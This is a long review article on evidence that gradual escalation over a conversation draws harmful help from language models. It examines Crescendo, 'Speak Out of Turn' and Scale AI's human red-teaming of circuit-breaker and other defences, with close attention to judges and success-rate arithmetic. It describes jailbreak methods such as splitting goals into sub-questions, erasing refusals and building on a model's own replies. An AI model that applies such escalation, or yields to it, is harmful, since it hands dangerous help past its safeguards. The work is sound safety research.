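# Evidence that gradual escalation over a conversation draws harmful help that single requests do not

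## The claim, and how compliance with harmful requests was measured before 2024

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text how to produce more of it. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions, but also to refuse some requests, such as those for malware or help with fraud. A jailbreak is an attempt to get round those refusals. Gradual escalation is a kind of jailbreak in which the conversation starts with acceptable requests and moves by small steps towards a harmful one. Since 2024, a series of studies have reported that models give help in such conversations that the same models refuse to give when a user asks for it outright.

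### What the claim says

To test the claim, an experimenter must keep the model, the harmful goal and the standard for what counts as help the same, and change only the approach. The result supports the claim if the model refuses when a user states the goal outright but helps when a conversation builds up to it.

Evidence for two weaker claims can easily be mistaken for evidence that gradual escalation draws out harmful help. The first is that long conversations weaken refusals, whatever they are about. If length alone explained the effect, several pages of harmless chat about gardening would weaken refusals as much as a careful build-up. The second is that more tries succeed more often. Language models normally choose their words with some randomness, so a model may refuse a request and then answer the same request a minute later, and a user with ten turns has ten chances to get an answer.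 Either effect alone could make conversations look more dangerous than single requests, but the remedies would differ. A developer could address the problem of extra tries by limiting retries, but that would do little against a build-up that works the first time.

Repeating a harmful request is enough to get harmful help from some models. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, a small open model that Meta released in 2023, and repeated each one 100 times without changing a word. On a single try, the model gave harmful help for none of the 50, according to an automated judge. Over 100 tries, the same judge found at least one harmful answer for half of them. The researchers also read the replies themselves, in what they call an informal check, and put the figure at about 42%. The requests did not escalate, so later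 work on escalation had to show an effect beyond that of repetition.

Not every attack that runs over several messages is an escalation. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), sorts such attacks into four overlapping kinds: those that escalate over a conversation, those that revise their strategy in response to the replies, those that explore several conversations in parallel, and those that divide the goal among separate sessions. A success rate for "multi-turn attacks" can mix all four.

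Social psychologists use the term "foot-in-the-door effect" for the idea that agreeing to a small request makes a person more likely to agree to a larger one. In the classic experiment, *Compliance without pressure* (Freedman and Fraser, 1966), researchers telephoned Californian housewives with a few questions about household products, and three days later asked to send five or six men to go through their cupboards for two hours. These women were more than twice as likely to agree as women who heard only the large request. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, a direct replication, reports that meta-analyses tend to find small effects and that nobody has again obtained one of the original size. It also reports that in 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but failed in Poland. Researchers who study escalation in language models borrowed the comparison. It describes the pattern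 well enough but doesn't explain it, because the housewives had to carry something over from a phone call three days earlier, whereas a model receives the whole transcript as input at every turn.

### The parts of a test

Every test of this kind needs a list of harmful goals, a model to test (the target model), an attacker, a judge and a budget. The attacker may be a person, a fixed script or another language model. In a single-turn test, the target model receives one message and the judge assesses its reply. In a multi-turn test, the target model answers several messages in one conversation, with the earlier messages still in its context.

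AdvBench is one of two lists of goals that recur throughout this literature. It comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, in which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) wrote 500 harmful behaviours as instructions (later users count 520). They remark that most models with safety training will not produce such content if someone asks directly. The list is useful here because compliance starts close to zero. One weakness of the list as a measure of danger is that it contains duplicates and near-duplicates, so Nguyen and colleagues used a subset of 50.

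In February 2024, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues released *HarmBench*, a set of 510 behaviours, 400 in text alone and 110 involving an image. They reserved 410 for testing so that nobody would tune an attack or a defence on them. To check how much a model's help would add to a search engine's, one of them spent ten minutes per behaviour looking for answers online. The search found answers for half of 20 AdvBench behaviours, but for none of 20 HarmBench "contextual" behaviours, which come with specific background material.

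Testers usually report the attack success rate, the share of harmful goals for which the judge finds that the target model gave the harmful help. The name is slightly misleading. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rate counts goals and doesn't measure the fraction of attacks that worked. A tester who makes fifty attempts at a goal and succeeds once can record the same success as a tester who makes one attempt and succeeds.

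Measured success rates depend heavily on how replies are judged. The crudest method counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Nguyen and colleagues applied it to an attack that translates requests into languages poorly represented in training data, and the measured success rate across three models was 96.0%. When a language model judged the replies using a stricter scoring guide, the rate was 2.7%. The researchers looked at 50 of the replies and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English. The stricter guide comes from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which found that existing judging methods significantly overstated success compared with human judgments.

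Judges also measure different things. Mazeika and colleagues trained HarmBench's judge to count any clear attempt at the harmful behaviour, including malware that would not run, because they wanted to measure willingness separately from skill. StrongREJECT scores how much useful information the reply contains. A model that agrees to a request and then writes nonsense therefore counts as complying under HarmBench's rule, but may not under StrongREJECT's.

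A judge's mistakes can manufacture a difference where there is none. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected measured rate as

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. In their example two systems both give way half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. The measured rates still come out at 46% and 60%, because the judge's errors run in different directions for the two systems. The same arithmetic applies to a comparison of single requests with conversations. A judge that raises more false alarms on long, winding transcripts than on short replies would report an escalation effect even if escalation did nothing.

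The last part of the measurement is the budget, which is the number of turns, retries and fresh conversations that the attacker may use per goal. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) notes that the budget and the stopping rule determine whether the reported number means success per attempt, success at any point, or time to the first success. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of a comparison with unequal budgets. An earlier paper had reported that one attack beat another on Llama 2 13B by 89% to 31%, but it had used the best of 392 replies per goal for the first attack and only one reply per goal for the second.

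### Success, written out

Li and colleagues give a formal version that covers conversations as well as single messages. Let N be the largest number of turns the budget allows. After each turn t the judge compares the target model's output with the harmful goal and returns a score, s_t. The attack succeeds if that score reaches a fixed threshold τ at any point:

there is some t ≤ N with s_t ≥ τ.

The first harmful turn is the smallest such t. If the judge scores five replies at 0, 0, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, the attack succeeds and the first harmful turn is the fourth. The attack success rate is the share of goals for which such a turn exists. A single-turn test is the case N = 1.

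Under this definition, a longer budget can raise a given attacker's success rate but never lower it, because a ten-turn conversation contains its own first five turns. Simply comparing N = 1 with N = 10 therefore doesn't separate the effect of the build-up from the effect of nine extra opportunities. The success rate also doesn't reflect when a model complies, so a model that first complies at turn two scores the same as one that first complies at turn nine.

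The judge may receive only the latest reply, which is the simplest design, or the whole conversation. The two designs can produce different verdicts, because an assistant can hand over several pieces of information that are harmful only in combination. A report of the first harmful turn is therefore incomplete unless it states which of the two the judge saw.

### Why tests and defences dealt in single messages

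None of this was in general use at the start of 2024. HarmBench uses a simpler success rate, the average of c(f(x), y) over N test cases x, where f(x) is the target model's reply to x and the classifier c returns 1 if that reply exhibits the behaviour y and 0 if it does not. The formula scores one reply to one input and has no term for a second turn. Mazeika and colleagues used it to test 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. AdvBench had a similar focus, since Zou and colleagues were looking for a single string of text that would make a model comply with as many harmful instructions as possible.

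Testers had decent reasons for using single requests. Mazeika and colleagues found that earlier papers had used at least nine different evaluation set-ups, whose results could not be compared with one another. The reply length that a tester allowed could by itself shift the success rate by up to 30%. The team fixed that length and removed the randomness from the model's choice of words, so that everybody would run the same test. Conversations are harder to standardise. Unless the tester scripts every message in advance, the second message depends on the reply to the first, so no two models face quite the same test.

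Researchers also designed defences around single messages. Alongside their benchmark, Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to refuse by exposing it to a constantly updated pool of attack messages from GCG, an automated method that searches for text to add to a request. GCG then succeeded on 5.9% of test cases against this model, compared with 30.2% against the next most robust model, Llama 2 13B Chat. The improvement was smaller against attacks that did not resemble GCG. If protection weakens from one kind of single message to another, there was little reason to expect it to extend to conversations that no one had trained on.

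Safety training had a similar gap, according to *Speak Out of Turn* (Zhou, Xiang and colleagues, 2024). Developers typically fine-tuned models on examples of refusals from exchanges of one question and one answer. They used longer dialogues for training on human ratings and for red-teaming, in which people try to make a model fail so that the developer can measure and fix the failure, but those dialogues tended to stay on one topic. Researchers had already extracted private data from ChatGPT in several steps in a 2023 paper, but there was no direct comparison between pursuing the same goals outright and over several turns.

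### What "Speak Out of Turn" found

In February 2024, Zhou and colleagues tested a multi-turn attack on five commercial models of the time. The attack splits a harmful question into less harmful sub-questions and puts them to the model over several turns. They split all the AdvBench goals twice, once by hand (2.43 sub-questions per goal on average, never more than four) and once with GPT-4. GPT-4 was also the main judge, and it assessed each conversation as a whole.

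The researchers asked outright, asked over several turns, and also merged the sub-questions into one message. The merged version is useful because it keeps the clever wording but removes the turns. The table gives the share of goals for which the judge found harm, using the hand-written sub-questions for the conversations.

| Target model | Asked outright (GPT-4 as judge) | Sub-questions in one message (GPT-4 as judge) | Sub-questions over several turns (GPT-4 as judge) | Sub-questions over several turns (Llama Guard as judge) |
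|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.4% | 17.5% | 56.1% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4 | 0.0% | 9.6% | 39.0% | 8.5% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 12.9% | 49.2% | 12.6% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 5.8% | 22.8% | 13.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 0.6% | 21.7% | 81.0% | 19.7% |

Under the GPT-4 judge, splitting the question accounts for part of the rise, and spreading it over several turns accounts for a larger part. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the weakness in conversations is real and that wording alone does not cause it. That seems a fair reading of the first three columns, though the judge has several replies to find fault with in a conversation and only one with the merged message.

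The last column is more troubling because Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to label dialogues safe or unsafe, found far less harm in the same kind of conversations. When GPT-4 is the target, switching judges lowers the figure about as much as merging the turns does. The ranking of the models changes too, with Claude 2 safest under one judge and GPT-4 under the other. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of the conversations run through GPT-4's API, and 3% to 6% of a smaller sample that the researchers ran by hand on the online version. After reviewing some cases by hand, Zhou and colleagues favor the GPT-4 judge, arguing that it picks up harm spread across a dialogue. They may well be right, but that review is weak evidence for settling a difference of thirty percentage points. The rate also depends on who writes the sub-questions. For Claude 2, it rises from 22.8% with the hand-written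 set to 62.3% with GPT-4's.

They also reported that conversations with more sub-questions, and therefore more turns, drew more verdicts of "harmful", higher severity scores and longer final replies. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the researchers sorted their existing conversations by length instead of assigning the number of turns at random. A goal that someone chose to split into four parts probably differs from one that split naturally into two. The conversations also had only about two to four turns, so we can infer little about a conversation of twenty.

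All five models are several generations old, so their rates are of historical interest. The study did not test gradual escalation. Its sub-questions were only loosely related, and they did not move towards the goal in small steps from an innocent start. Crescendo, an attack that does escalate in this way, followed in April 2024.

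## April 2024: the first automated escalation tests

On 2 April 2024, Microsoft researchers Russinovich, Salem and Eldan published *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. The paper studies Crescendo, an escalation attack in which each message builds on the model's previous reply. They first carried out the attack by hand. They then built Crescendomation, a program that uses a language model as the attacker, so they could run the attack many times per goal and report a success rate instead of a collection of examples.

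Early coverage led with perfect scores on fairly mild tasks. SC Media's *Microsoft's 'AI Watchdog' defends against new LLM jailbreak method* reported 100% success against four models for election misinformation and profane rants. Russinovich and colleagues revised the paper in February 2025 and presented it at USENIX Security that August. Newer models have since replaced every model it tested, so its success rates are out of date, and later studies repeated the test on newer models.

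### The test by hand

The researchers wrote 15 harmful tasks and tried ten of them by hand on seven models: GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Gemini Ultra, Claude 2, Claude 3, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B. They made at most four attempts per task. When a model refused a message, they usually edited it and sent it again, which removed the refusal from the conversation. If a chat service had no edit function, they started a new chat.

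The researchers succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task. The exception was a recipe for methamphetamine, which they never got from Gemini Ultra. In two other cases, an output filter in Google's chat service blocked Gemini Pro's finished answer. The researchers still counted these as successes, because the model gave the answer through its developer interface without the filter.

This is strong evidence that such conversations exist for almost any pairing of these models and tasks, but weak evidence about why they work. The testers had invented the attack, had four tries and could erase refusals, and they did not try outright requests with the same persistence for comparison. The paper shows ChatGPT and Gemini Ultra refusing one outright request, but gives no success rate for outright requests across the ten tasks.

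The tasks also vary widely in severity, though a success on any of them counts the same. They include the drug recipe and a white nationalist manifesto, but also a profane rant about inflation, a story with a knife fight, and a blog post about Joe Biden's supposed cognitive decline.

### The automated test and its margins

GPT-4 wrote the attacker's messages in the automated test. The main comparison targeted GPT-4 and Gemini Pro with the 50-goal subset of AdvBench. The budget was ten independent conversations per goal, each with at most ten turns and ten erased refusals.

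Russinovich and colleagues compared Crescendo with four other attacks. Many-shot jailbreaking (MSJ) sends one long message full of examples of a model complying. In PAIR, a language model keeps rewriting a single message based on the target model's replies. The Contextual Interaction Attack (CIA) asks a prepared series of questions before the harmful one, and Chain of Attack (CoA) adjusts its messages over several turns to bring the conversation closer to the goal.

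The table gives two rates for each. The average rate is the share of runs in which the judge found at least one successful reply. The "at least once" rate is the share of goals for which at least one run succeeded.

| Attack | Form | GPT-4, average | GPT-4, at least once | Gemini Pro, average | Gemini Pro, at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | several turns | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |
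| PAIR | one message, rewritten | 40.0% | 76% | 33.0% | 80% |
| MSJ | one message | 37.0% | 86% | 35.4% | 88% |
| CIA | several turns | 35.6% | 82% | 42.4% | 92% |
| CoA | several turns | 22.0% | 22% | 24.0% | 24% |

According to the paper's abstract, Crescendo's lead is 29–61% on GPT-4 and 49–71% on Gemini Pro. The gaps between the average rates are 16 to 34 percentage points on GPT-4 and 40 to 59 points on Gemini Pro. The published figures match those gaps divided by Crescendo's own rate (16.2 / 56.2 is 29%). A percentage lead is usually measured against the rival's rate, which would make it about 40% to 155% on GPT-4.

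Crescendo also outperformed MSJ against GPT-4 on 100 randomly chosen HarmBench tasks, with an average success rate of 63.2% compared with 38.9%. It succeeded at least once on 91 of the tasks, and the researchers later succeeded on the other nine by carrying out the attack manually.

### What the comparison leaves open

Crescendo does lead under this judge, but having several turns can't fully explain its lead, because CIA and CoA are multi-turn attacks too. On GPT-4, both did worse than the two single-message attacks. On Gemini Pro, CIA did better than both single-message attacks and CoA did worse. The rest of Crescendo's lead must come from how it uses its turns or how much the program lets it try.

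The comparison also has no condition in which someone simply asks. Zhou and colleagues had found almost no compliance with outright AdvBench requests on GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, so the gap between asking and escalating was probably large. But they used a different judge and one request per goal, whereas Crescendo had up to a hundred judged replies per goal. Nguyen and colleagues give the arithmetic for independent tries. If each has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

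1 − (1 − p)^K,

which for p = 1% and K = 90 is about 60%.

That makes the 98% and 100% figures hard to interpret on their own. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that any attack scored by its best result should have to beat simply repeating the original request. They sampled 50 replies from Llama 2 7B to each of 160 unaltered requests, with the randomness of its word choice set very high, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model had reached 88% with a similar number of tries, though with a different judge. Many of the 160 requests were not very harmful, and Russinovich and colleagues used a much lower randomness setting, so repetition would surely have done worse in their test, but they didn't measure how much worse.

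The average rate is a better guide because it treats each run separately, but a Crescendo run can give the judge up to ten replies to score, compared with one for an MSJ run. CoA's two rates are identical because the researchers ran it only once, at its default settings, instead of ten times. They also had to rebuild MSJ from its published description, using examples from a different dataset and only 100 of them instead of the suggested 128. A stronger version of MSJ might have narrowed the gap.

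Some of the automated attack's successes came on the first turn, without any escalation. For the researchers' own 15 tasks, the paper lists the smallest number of turns in which the attack succeeded on each of five models. That number is one in 13 of the 75 combinations of task and model, mostly for milder tasks such as climate misinformation and the Biden post. Most of the other combinations took two to four turns. The highest counts included seven turns for the methamphetamine recipe and ten for a sexually explicit scene, both on Claude 3.

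More severe tasks were not always harder to elicit. GPT-4 produced a botulinum toxin recipe in as few as three turns, but took at least seven to produce the explicit scene. The judge compared each text with the task description and did not test whether a recipe would work.

### Erased refusals

When the target model refused or a content filter was triggered, Crescendomation deleted the offending message from the target model's history and tried another. The attacking model kept a record of the refusal and used it to adjust later attempts.

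Russinovich and colleagues measured how much erasures helped by running the 15 tasks on GPT-4 with zero, five and ten allowed. The effect depended on the task. The Biden post succeeded every time without erasures, but the manifesto was difficult without them. Doubling the number of turns only partly made up for the lack of erasures.

There is some evidence that leaving a refusal in the conversation makes later unsafe replies much less likely. Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, ran automated five-turn conversations with six models in seven languages. The judge found an unsafe reply in 54.7% of conversations overall, but in only 6.64% of those where the target model refused at the start and the refusal stayed in the conversation. Part of this gap is an artefact, because the overall figure includes conversations where the first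 reply was unsafe, which can't happen when the first reply is a refusal. Models also presumably refuse the most blatant openings, and those may be harder for the attacker to recover from whether or not the refusal stays. Nobody assigned refusals at random, so the comparison can't separate these explanations.

Whether erasing refusals is unfair depends on what the rate is meant to describe. A determined attacker can erase them, since ChatGPT and Gemini both let users edit and resubmit a message, and anyone using a developer interface controls the whole history. Single-message attacks don't carry refusals forward either, so erasure gives Crescendo no obvious advantage over PAIR. But 56.2% is probably too high for a user who drifts towards a harmful request in an ordinary conversation, where every refusal stays in the history.

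### GPT-4 as judge

GPT-4 also judged the replies, giving each a yes-or-no verdict, a score from 0 to 100 and an explanation. It assessed only the latest reply against the task, not the whole conversation.

The judge sometimes recognized that a reply accomplished the task but still didn't mark it as a success, because the reply broke safety rules. The researchers added a second round of GPT-4 judging, the Secondary Judge, to check the first judge's explanations and reverse such verdicts. They acknowledge that it also produces false positives and false negatives, at what they describe as a much lower rate, but they give no figure. They also read the highest-scoring results themselves to remove false successes. These checks make the best successes credible but do little to verify the average success rate, which also depends on borderline replies.

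Crescendomation also passed each verdict back to the attacking model before it wrote its next message. The attack therefore searched for replies that GPT-4 would judge successful, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that choosing among many replies can amplify a judge's false positives. *AI Security Leaderboard*, a 2026 benchmark paper, reports that its automated judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless replies in a set that people had labelled. At that rate, if the errors were independent, about a fifth of harmless ten-reply conversations would contain at least one false positive. The true share would probably be lower for Crescendo, because its early replies are plainly harmless.

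Judges can also make equally large errors in the other direction, by missing real successes. The same judge missed 23.6% of them. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared three general-purpose models with human labels on 596 replies and found that the models caught between 6% and 65% of the successes. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six judging methods, partly on 330 replies to eight attacks, including Crescendo. None of these replies was a refusal, but people had labelled only 73 of them as successes. One widely used method was wrong about 35% of the time when it labelled a reply in this set as a success.

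None of these studies tested the judge that Russinovich and colleagues used, so we can't tell from them whether 56.2% is too high or too low, but they show that either is possible. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), a follow-up from the same company, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues found that model judges did not always match the researchers' own definition of success. They manually carried out the five attacks they wanted to study closely.

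To check the judge's scores, the Crescendo team also ran replies through two commercial content filters, Google's Perspective API and Microsoft's Azure Content Filter. The team regards the results as supporting the judge, but the agreement is inconsistent. GPT-4's best reply on the climate hoax task scored 100 out of 100 with the judge and 0 with Azure, which has no category for misinformation. For the manifesto task on Llama 2, the judge never gave a score above 0, while Azure gave its maximum severity of 7. The filters measure how violent, hateful or sexual a text is, not whether it accomplishes the task.

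### The role of the model's earlier replies

Russinovich and colleagues believe that Crescendo works because the model's own replies accumulate until they outweigh its safety training. To test this, they removed or changed parts of a short conversation that had already gotten Llama 2 70B to produce profanity. They measured compliance by the probability that the next reply would begin with a word of agreement instead of the usual start of a refusal.

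The model had a 99.9% chance of complying with the last message after the full build-up, but only a 17.3% chance without the opening exchange. The team also added the model's preceding reply one sentence at a time, and compliance generally rose as more of the reply was included. Removing the most influential sentence made little difference in the end, so the effect seems to come from the accumulated text rather than any single sentence.

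In a further condition, the researchers kept the whole build-up but made the last message more explicit, and compliance fell below 1%. If earlier agreement had made the model generally more willing, as the foot-in-the-door comparison suggests, the build-up should have raised compliance with the explicit version too. It seems more likely that the build-up worked by letting the last message leave its request implicit. This is the closest thing in the study to a controlled comparison, but it can't settle the question, since it tested one mild task on one model, using a conversation chosen because it had worked.

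Bullwinkel and colleagues found further support for this when they gave the model each of their five successful conversations as a single user message, with the earlier replies pasted in as text. The model's internal representation of the final answer hardly changed, and the attack generally still worked. So the model doesn't need to have agreed to anything in an earlier turn. The text of the conversation appears to be enough, which is a problem for any explanation that relies on commitment. Later controlled comparisons tested whether the text has to escalate.

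The content of the replies does seem to matter. When the Crescendo team took messages from successful conversations with one model and sent them unchanged to another, the Biden post still succeeded at least 90% of the time, but the success rates for the manifesto and the explicit scene dropped to nearly zero. Some of the messages referred to replies that the new model had never given.

### How the defences fared

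The study tested two defences, Self-Reminder and Goal Prioritization, with GPT-4 as the target. Both wrap each user message in text that reminds the model to put its principles first. They made the attack less successful on the harder tasks, such as the toxin recipe, but made little difference to climate misinformation or the Biden post. Allowing more turns and erasures restored some of the attack's success. Russinovich and colleagues count a task as broken if at least one run succeeds, which is a reasonable standard for a security team but doesn't show how much a defence slows an attacker.

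In April 2024, *How Microsoft discovers and mitigates evolving attacks against AI guardrails* described a defense that, unlike a reminder attached to every message, helps a system detect where a conversation is heading. Microsoft's standard filters checked each message separately and found nothing wrong. When its engineers gave the same filters the whole conversation, without otherwise improving them, Crescendo became significantly less effective. If the result holds up, it suggests that much of the weakness came from checking messages separately. But Microsoft published no rates, and no count of harmless conversations that the filters stopped by mistake.

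The attack's inventors, Russinovich and Salem, were less hopeful a year later. In July 2025, they wrote in *Crescendo* that they knew of no defence against multi-turn jailbreaks except output filters. This claim is hard to reconcile with their company's account.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran the automated attack against circuit breakers, a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing when it begins to produce harmful text. The judge counted 54.2% of the attacks on a protected Llama 3 8B model as successful. The developers of circuit breakers had reported an average success rate of 3.8% for single-turn attacks not used in training. The two tests used different goals and judges, so their results are only roughly comparable.

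## August 2024: human experts against defences tested on single prompts

The models in the first Crescendo tests had only their developers' ordinary safety training. In the summer of 2024, several research groups published stronger defences and reported that automated attacks rarely got past them. Nearly all of those attacks sent a single message. In August, researchers at Scale AI, a company that tests models for commercial clients, had professional red-teamers attack four of the defences in conversation. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, report that the red-teamers got harmful help with 52% to 88% of their goals, depending on the defence.

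The study compares conversations held by people with single messages sent by programs, so the type of attacker differs as well as the number of turns. It was not designed to test gradual escalation in particular.

### The four defences

All four are modified versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta.

Representation rerouting (RR) is the circuit-breaker method that Bullwinkel and colleagues later attacked with Crescendo. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained a copy of the model so that its internal state during harmful text no longer resembles the original model's. If h is the original model's representation of a harmful passage and h′ is the new one, training pushes

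max(0, cos(h, h′))

towards zero, while a second term keeps the representation of harmless text where it was. When the method works, a harmful answer turns into a refusal or gibberish.

CYGNET is a closed model from Gray Swan AI, where several of the same researchers worked. It combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling internal representations. Zou and colleagues tried nine attacks and a plain request on each model. The average success rate was 38.1% on ordinary Llama 3, 3.8% on RR and 0.8% on CYGNET. The only attack that worked on CYGNET directly changes the numbers that the model computes from words, which no chat user can do.

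Latent adversarial training (LAT) alters a model's internal activations during training to push it towards a harmful answer, and trains it to refuse anyway. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested a Llama 3 8B model trained this way against five attacks and plain requests, and none succeeded more than 6.8% of the time. They also managed to jailbreak the model by hand, though they found this relatively difficult.

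Ordinary safety training uses examples that put the refusal in the first few words, so a model that doesn't refuse immediately seldom refuses later. Across 800 attack queries, Llama 3 8B refused 478 times within its first five tokens (words or parts of words) and only twice after that. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) describes decoupled refusal training (DERTA), which trains models to break off a harmful answer and refuse at any point in it. On Llama 3 70B, a much larger model than the one Scale AI tested, DERTA reduced the average success rate of six attacks from 70.6% to 8.8%.

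None of these papers reports a success rate for multi-turn conversations. Zou and colleagues limit their claim to single-turn conversations, but they state this limit only in the closing section. In the abstract, they write that the method works "even in the presence of powerful unseen attacks".

### The rules of the test

Li and colleagues used 240 HarmBench goals, leaving out the ones about copyright. Misinformation, illegal activities and cybercrime each account for a little over 50 goals, chemical and biological harm for 42, and harassment or other harms for the remaining 39.

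For each goal, a red-teamer had up to 30 minutes in a chat window and then graded the attempt as failed, partly successful or fully successful. If it was only partly successful, a second red-teamer started over without seeing the first one's work. A reviewer checked each claimed success against HarmBench's definition. If the reviewer rejected it, a third red-teamer tried, and a second reviewer checked that attempt. Finally, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the approved successes and could reject them but not add new ones. A single goal could therefore take up to 90 minutes of red-teaming.

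Most of the red-teamers had already tested at least three leading language models before release. At least six red-teamers attacked each defence. They could not see the model's internals, edit its replies or write the opening of its answer, but they could choose between three settings for the randomness of its wording.

The red-teamers could send any number of messages within the 30 minutes. Their survey comments, which the paper reprints, also mention restarting conversations and continuing from an earlier point. That has much the same effect as erasing refusals in Crescendo, so the same caution applies to these rates.

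Li and colleagues compared the human red-teamers with six automated attacks, run at HarmBench's default settings. The attacks were GCG and PAIR, which earlier studies had also used, and AutoDAN, AutoPrompt, GPTFuzzer and Zero-Shot. All six put everything into one message. GCG and AutoPrompt had one large advantage over the red-teamers because they work from the model's weights. The researchers also calculated a combined rate, labelled "Pass@6" on the project's web page, which counts a goal as achieved if any of the six attacks achieved it.

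### Results

The researchers did not run the automated attacks on CYGNET. For that model they cite the developers' own figures, which cover three of the six attacks.

| Defence | Red-teamers | Six attacks combined | Best single attack | Lead of red-teamers over combined rate | Mean time to a human success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% (PAIR) | 43.4 points | 13.9 minutes |
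| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% (PAIR) | 65.4 points | 17.3 minutes |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% (GCG) | 19.6 points | 12.6 minutes |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0.0% (cited) | 0.0% (cited) | no direct comparison | 16.5 minutes |

According to the abstract, human success rates exceeded 70% against defences that had reported single-digit rates. That is true of LAT and CYGNET, but the red-teamers achieved only about half the goals against RR. DERTA had already failed against single messages in Scale AI's own runs, so the 87.9% human success rate against it adds little evidence that conversations expose weaknesses single messages miss.

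Against RR, PAIR succeeded on 5.4% of goals here and 7.5% in the developers' tests, and GCG succeeded on 2.9% and 2.5%. Because the two sets of results are close, the low automated rates don't seem to come from carelessly run attacks, though both teams could have underestimated what a more determined automated attacker would achieve.

The red-teamers reached CYGNET through Gray Swan's developer interface, where a conversation can continue after the circuit breaker fires, while the company's chat page ends the conversation at that point. To match the chat page, the published rate of 70.4% counts only the 169 goals that the red-teamers achieved before the circuit breaker fired. Including the 17 achieved afterwards raises the rate to 77.5%. The researchers warn against comparing 70.4% directly with 0%, partly because the model may have had different standing instructions in the two sets of tests.

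Even so, a low success rate under single-message attacks did not predict resistance to human red-teamers, whatever the reason people did better. It also did not predict which defence would resist them better. CYGNET beat RR under the automated attacks, but the red-teamers broke CYGNET more often, so a developer choosing between the two on the published rates would have picked the one more vulnerable to skilled people.

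RR may have done better partly because it also disrupts harmless conversations, and a defence that does so will stop some harmful ones too. Several red-teamers reported that once RR had produced gibberish, the conversation was ruined and they had to restart or go back. One complained that it also blocked legitimate questions around a sensitive subject. Zou and colleagues had found that RR needlessly refused 6.2% of ordinary single requests, compared with 2.2% for unmodified Llama 3. Without a count of the harmless conversations RR disrupted, we can't tell how much of its advantage came from this.

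The study also did not include an undefended Llama 3, so we don't know how much any of the defences hindered the red-teamers. We know only that the red-teamers often got past each of the four.

The average times to success are hard to interpret because they cover only successful attempts. Attacks on RR succeeded least often, but the successful ones took less time on average than those on LAT and CYGNET. A defence that blocks all attacks with difficult goals can have a short average time because only attacks with easy goals succeed.

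### Whether the judging was fair

Li and colleagues used different procedures to judge the automated and human attacks. For the automated attacks, GPT-4o judged the replies first, and people reviewed those it flagged. For the red-teamers' attacks, people judged first, and GPT-4o could only discard attacks they had judged successful. Li and colleagues justify the difference by saying that GPT-4o made different mistakes on the two kinds of attack.

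On the automated attacks, GPT-4o flagged 464 replies as harmful. Human reviewers checked all of these and 100 random replies it had judged harmless. They found no missed successes among the 100 but many false alarms among the 464, often because the reply covered only part of the goal or was harmful in an unrelated way. On the human conversations, GPT-4o checked every reply and flagged the conversation if it flagged any of them. Because GPT-4o only filtered successes that reviewers had already approved, this rule could not inflate the human attackers' success rate, as it might have if GPT-4o had been the only judge. GPT-4o removed between 6% and 12% of the approved successes.

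This seems a good answer to the charge of unequal judging. One hundred replies is a small sample, and a true miss rate of about 3% could still produce no misses in it. Six attacks, three defences and 240 goals gave 4,320 replies, of which GPT-4o classified 3,856 as harmless. A 3% miss rate among those would mean about 116 missed successes. Even if each was on a goal that no other attack achieved, they would raise the combined rate by only about 16 points on average, far less than the gaps for RR and LAT.

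The published success rates for automated attacks may be too high. The researchers write that they counted an automated success only when GPT-4o and a person agreed. But the rates for the three open defences, converted back into numbers of goals, add up to exactly 464, the number that GPT-4o flagged before anyone had reviewed them. The table therefore appears to give the rates before the human check. If so, the gap between human red-teamers and automated attacks is larger than the paper reports.

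### What changed along with the number of turns

The human red-teamers' attacks differed from the automated ones in who chose the words, whether the attack could run over several turns, and how many tries were made. The study never varies one of these while holding the others fixed. Crescendo, an automated multi-turn attack, would have been the obvious way to separate the effect of a human attacker from the effect of multiple turns, but Li and colleagues left it out because its code was not yet public.

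Other work on RR fills part of the gap. The developers' own tests included a collection of jailbreak messages that people had written. Bullwinkel and colleagues later added tests with automated conversations. The table shows their results alongside Scale AI's.

| Attacks on RR | One message | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Automated | 8.3% of goals (Li and colleagues, six attacks combined) | 54.2% of runs (Bullwinkel and colleagues, Crescendo) |
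| Written by people | 0.0% (Zou and colleagues, ready-made messages) | 51.7% of goals (Li and colleagues) |

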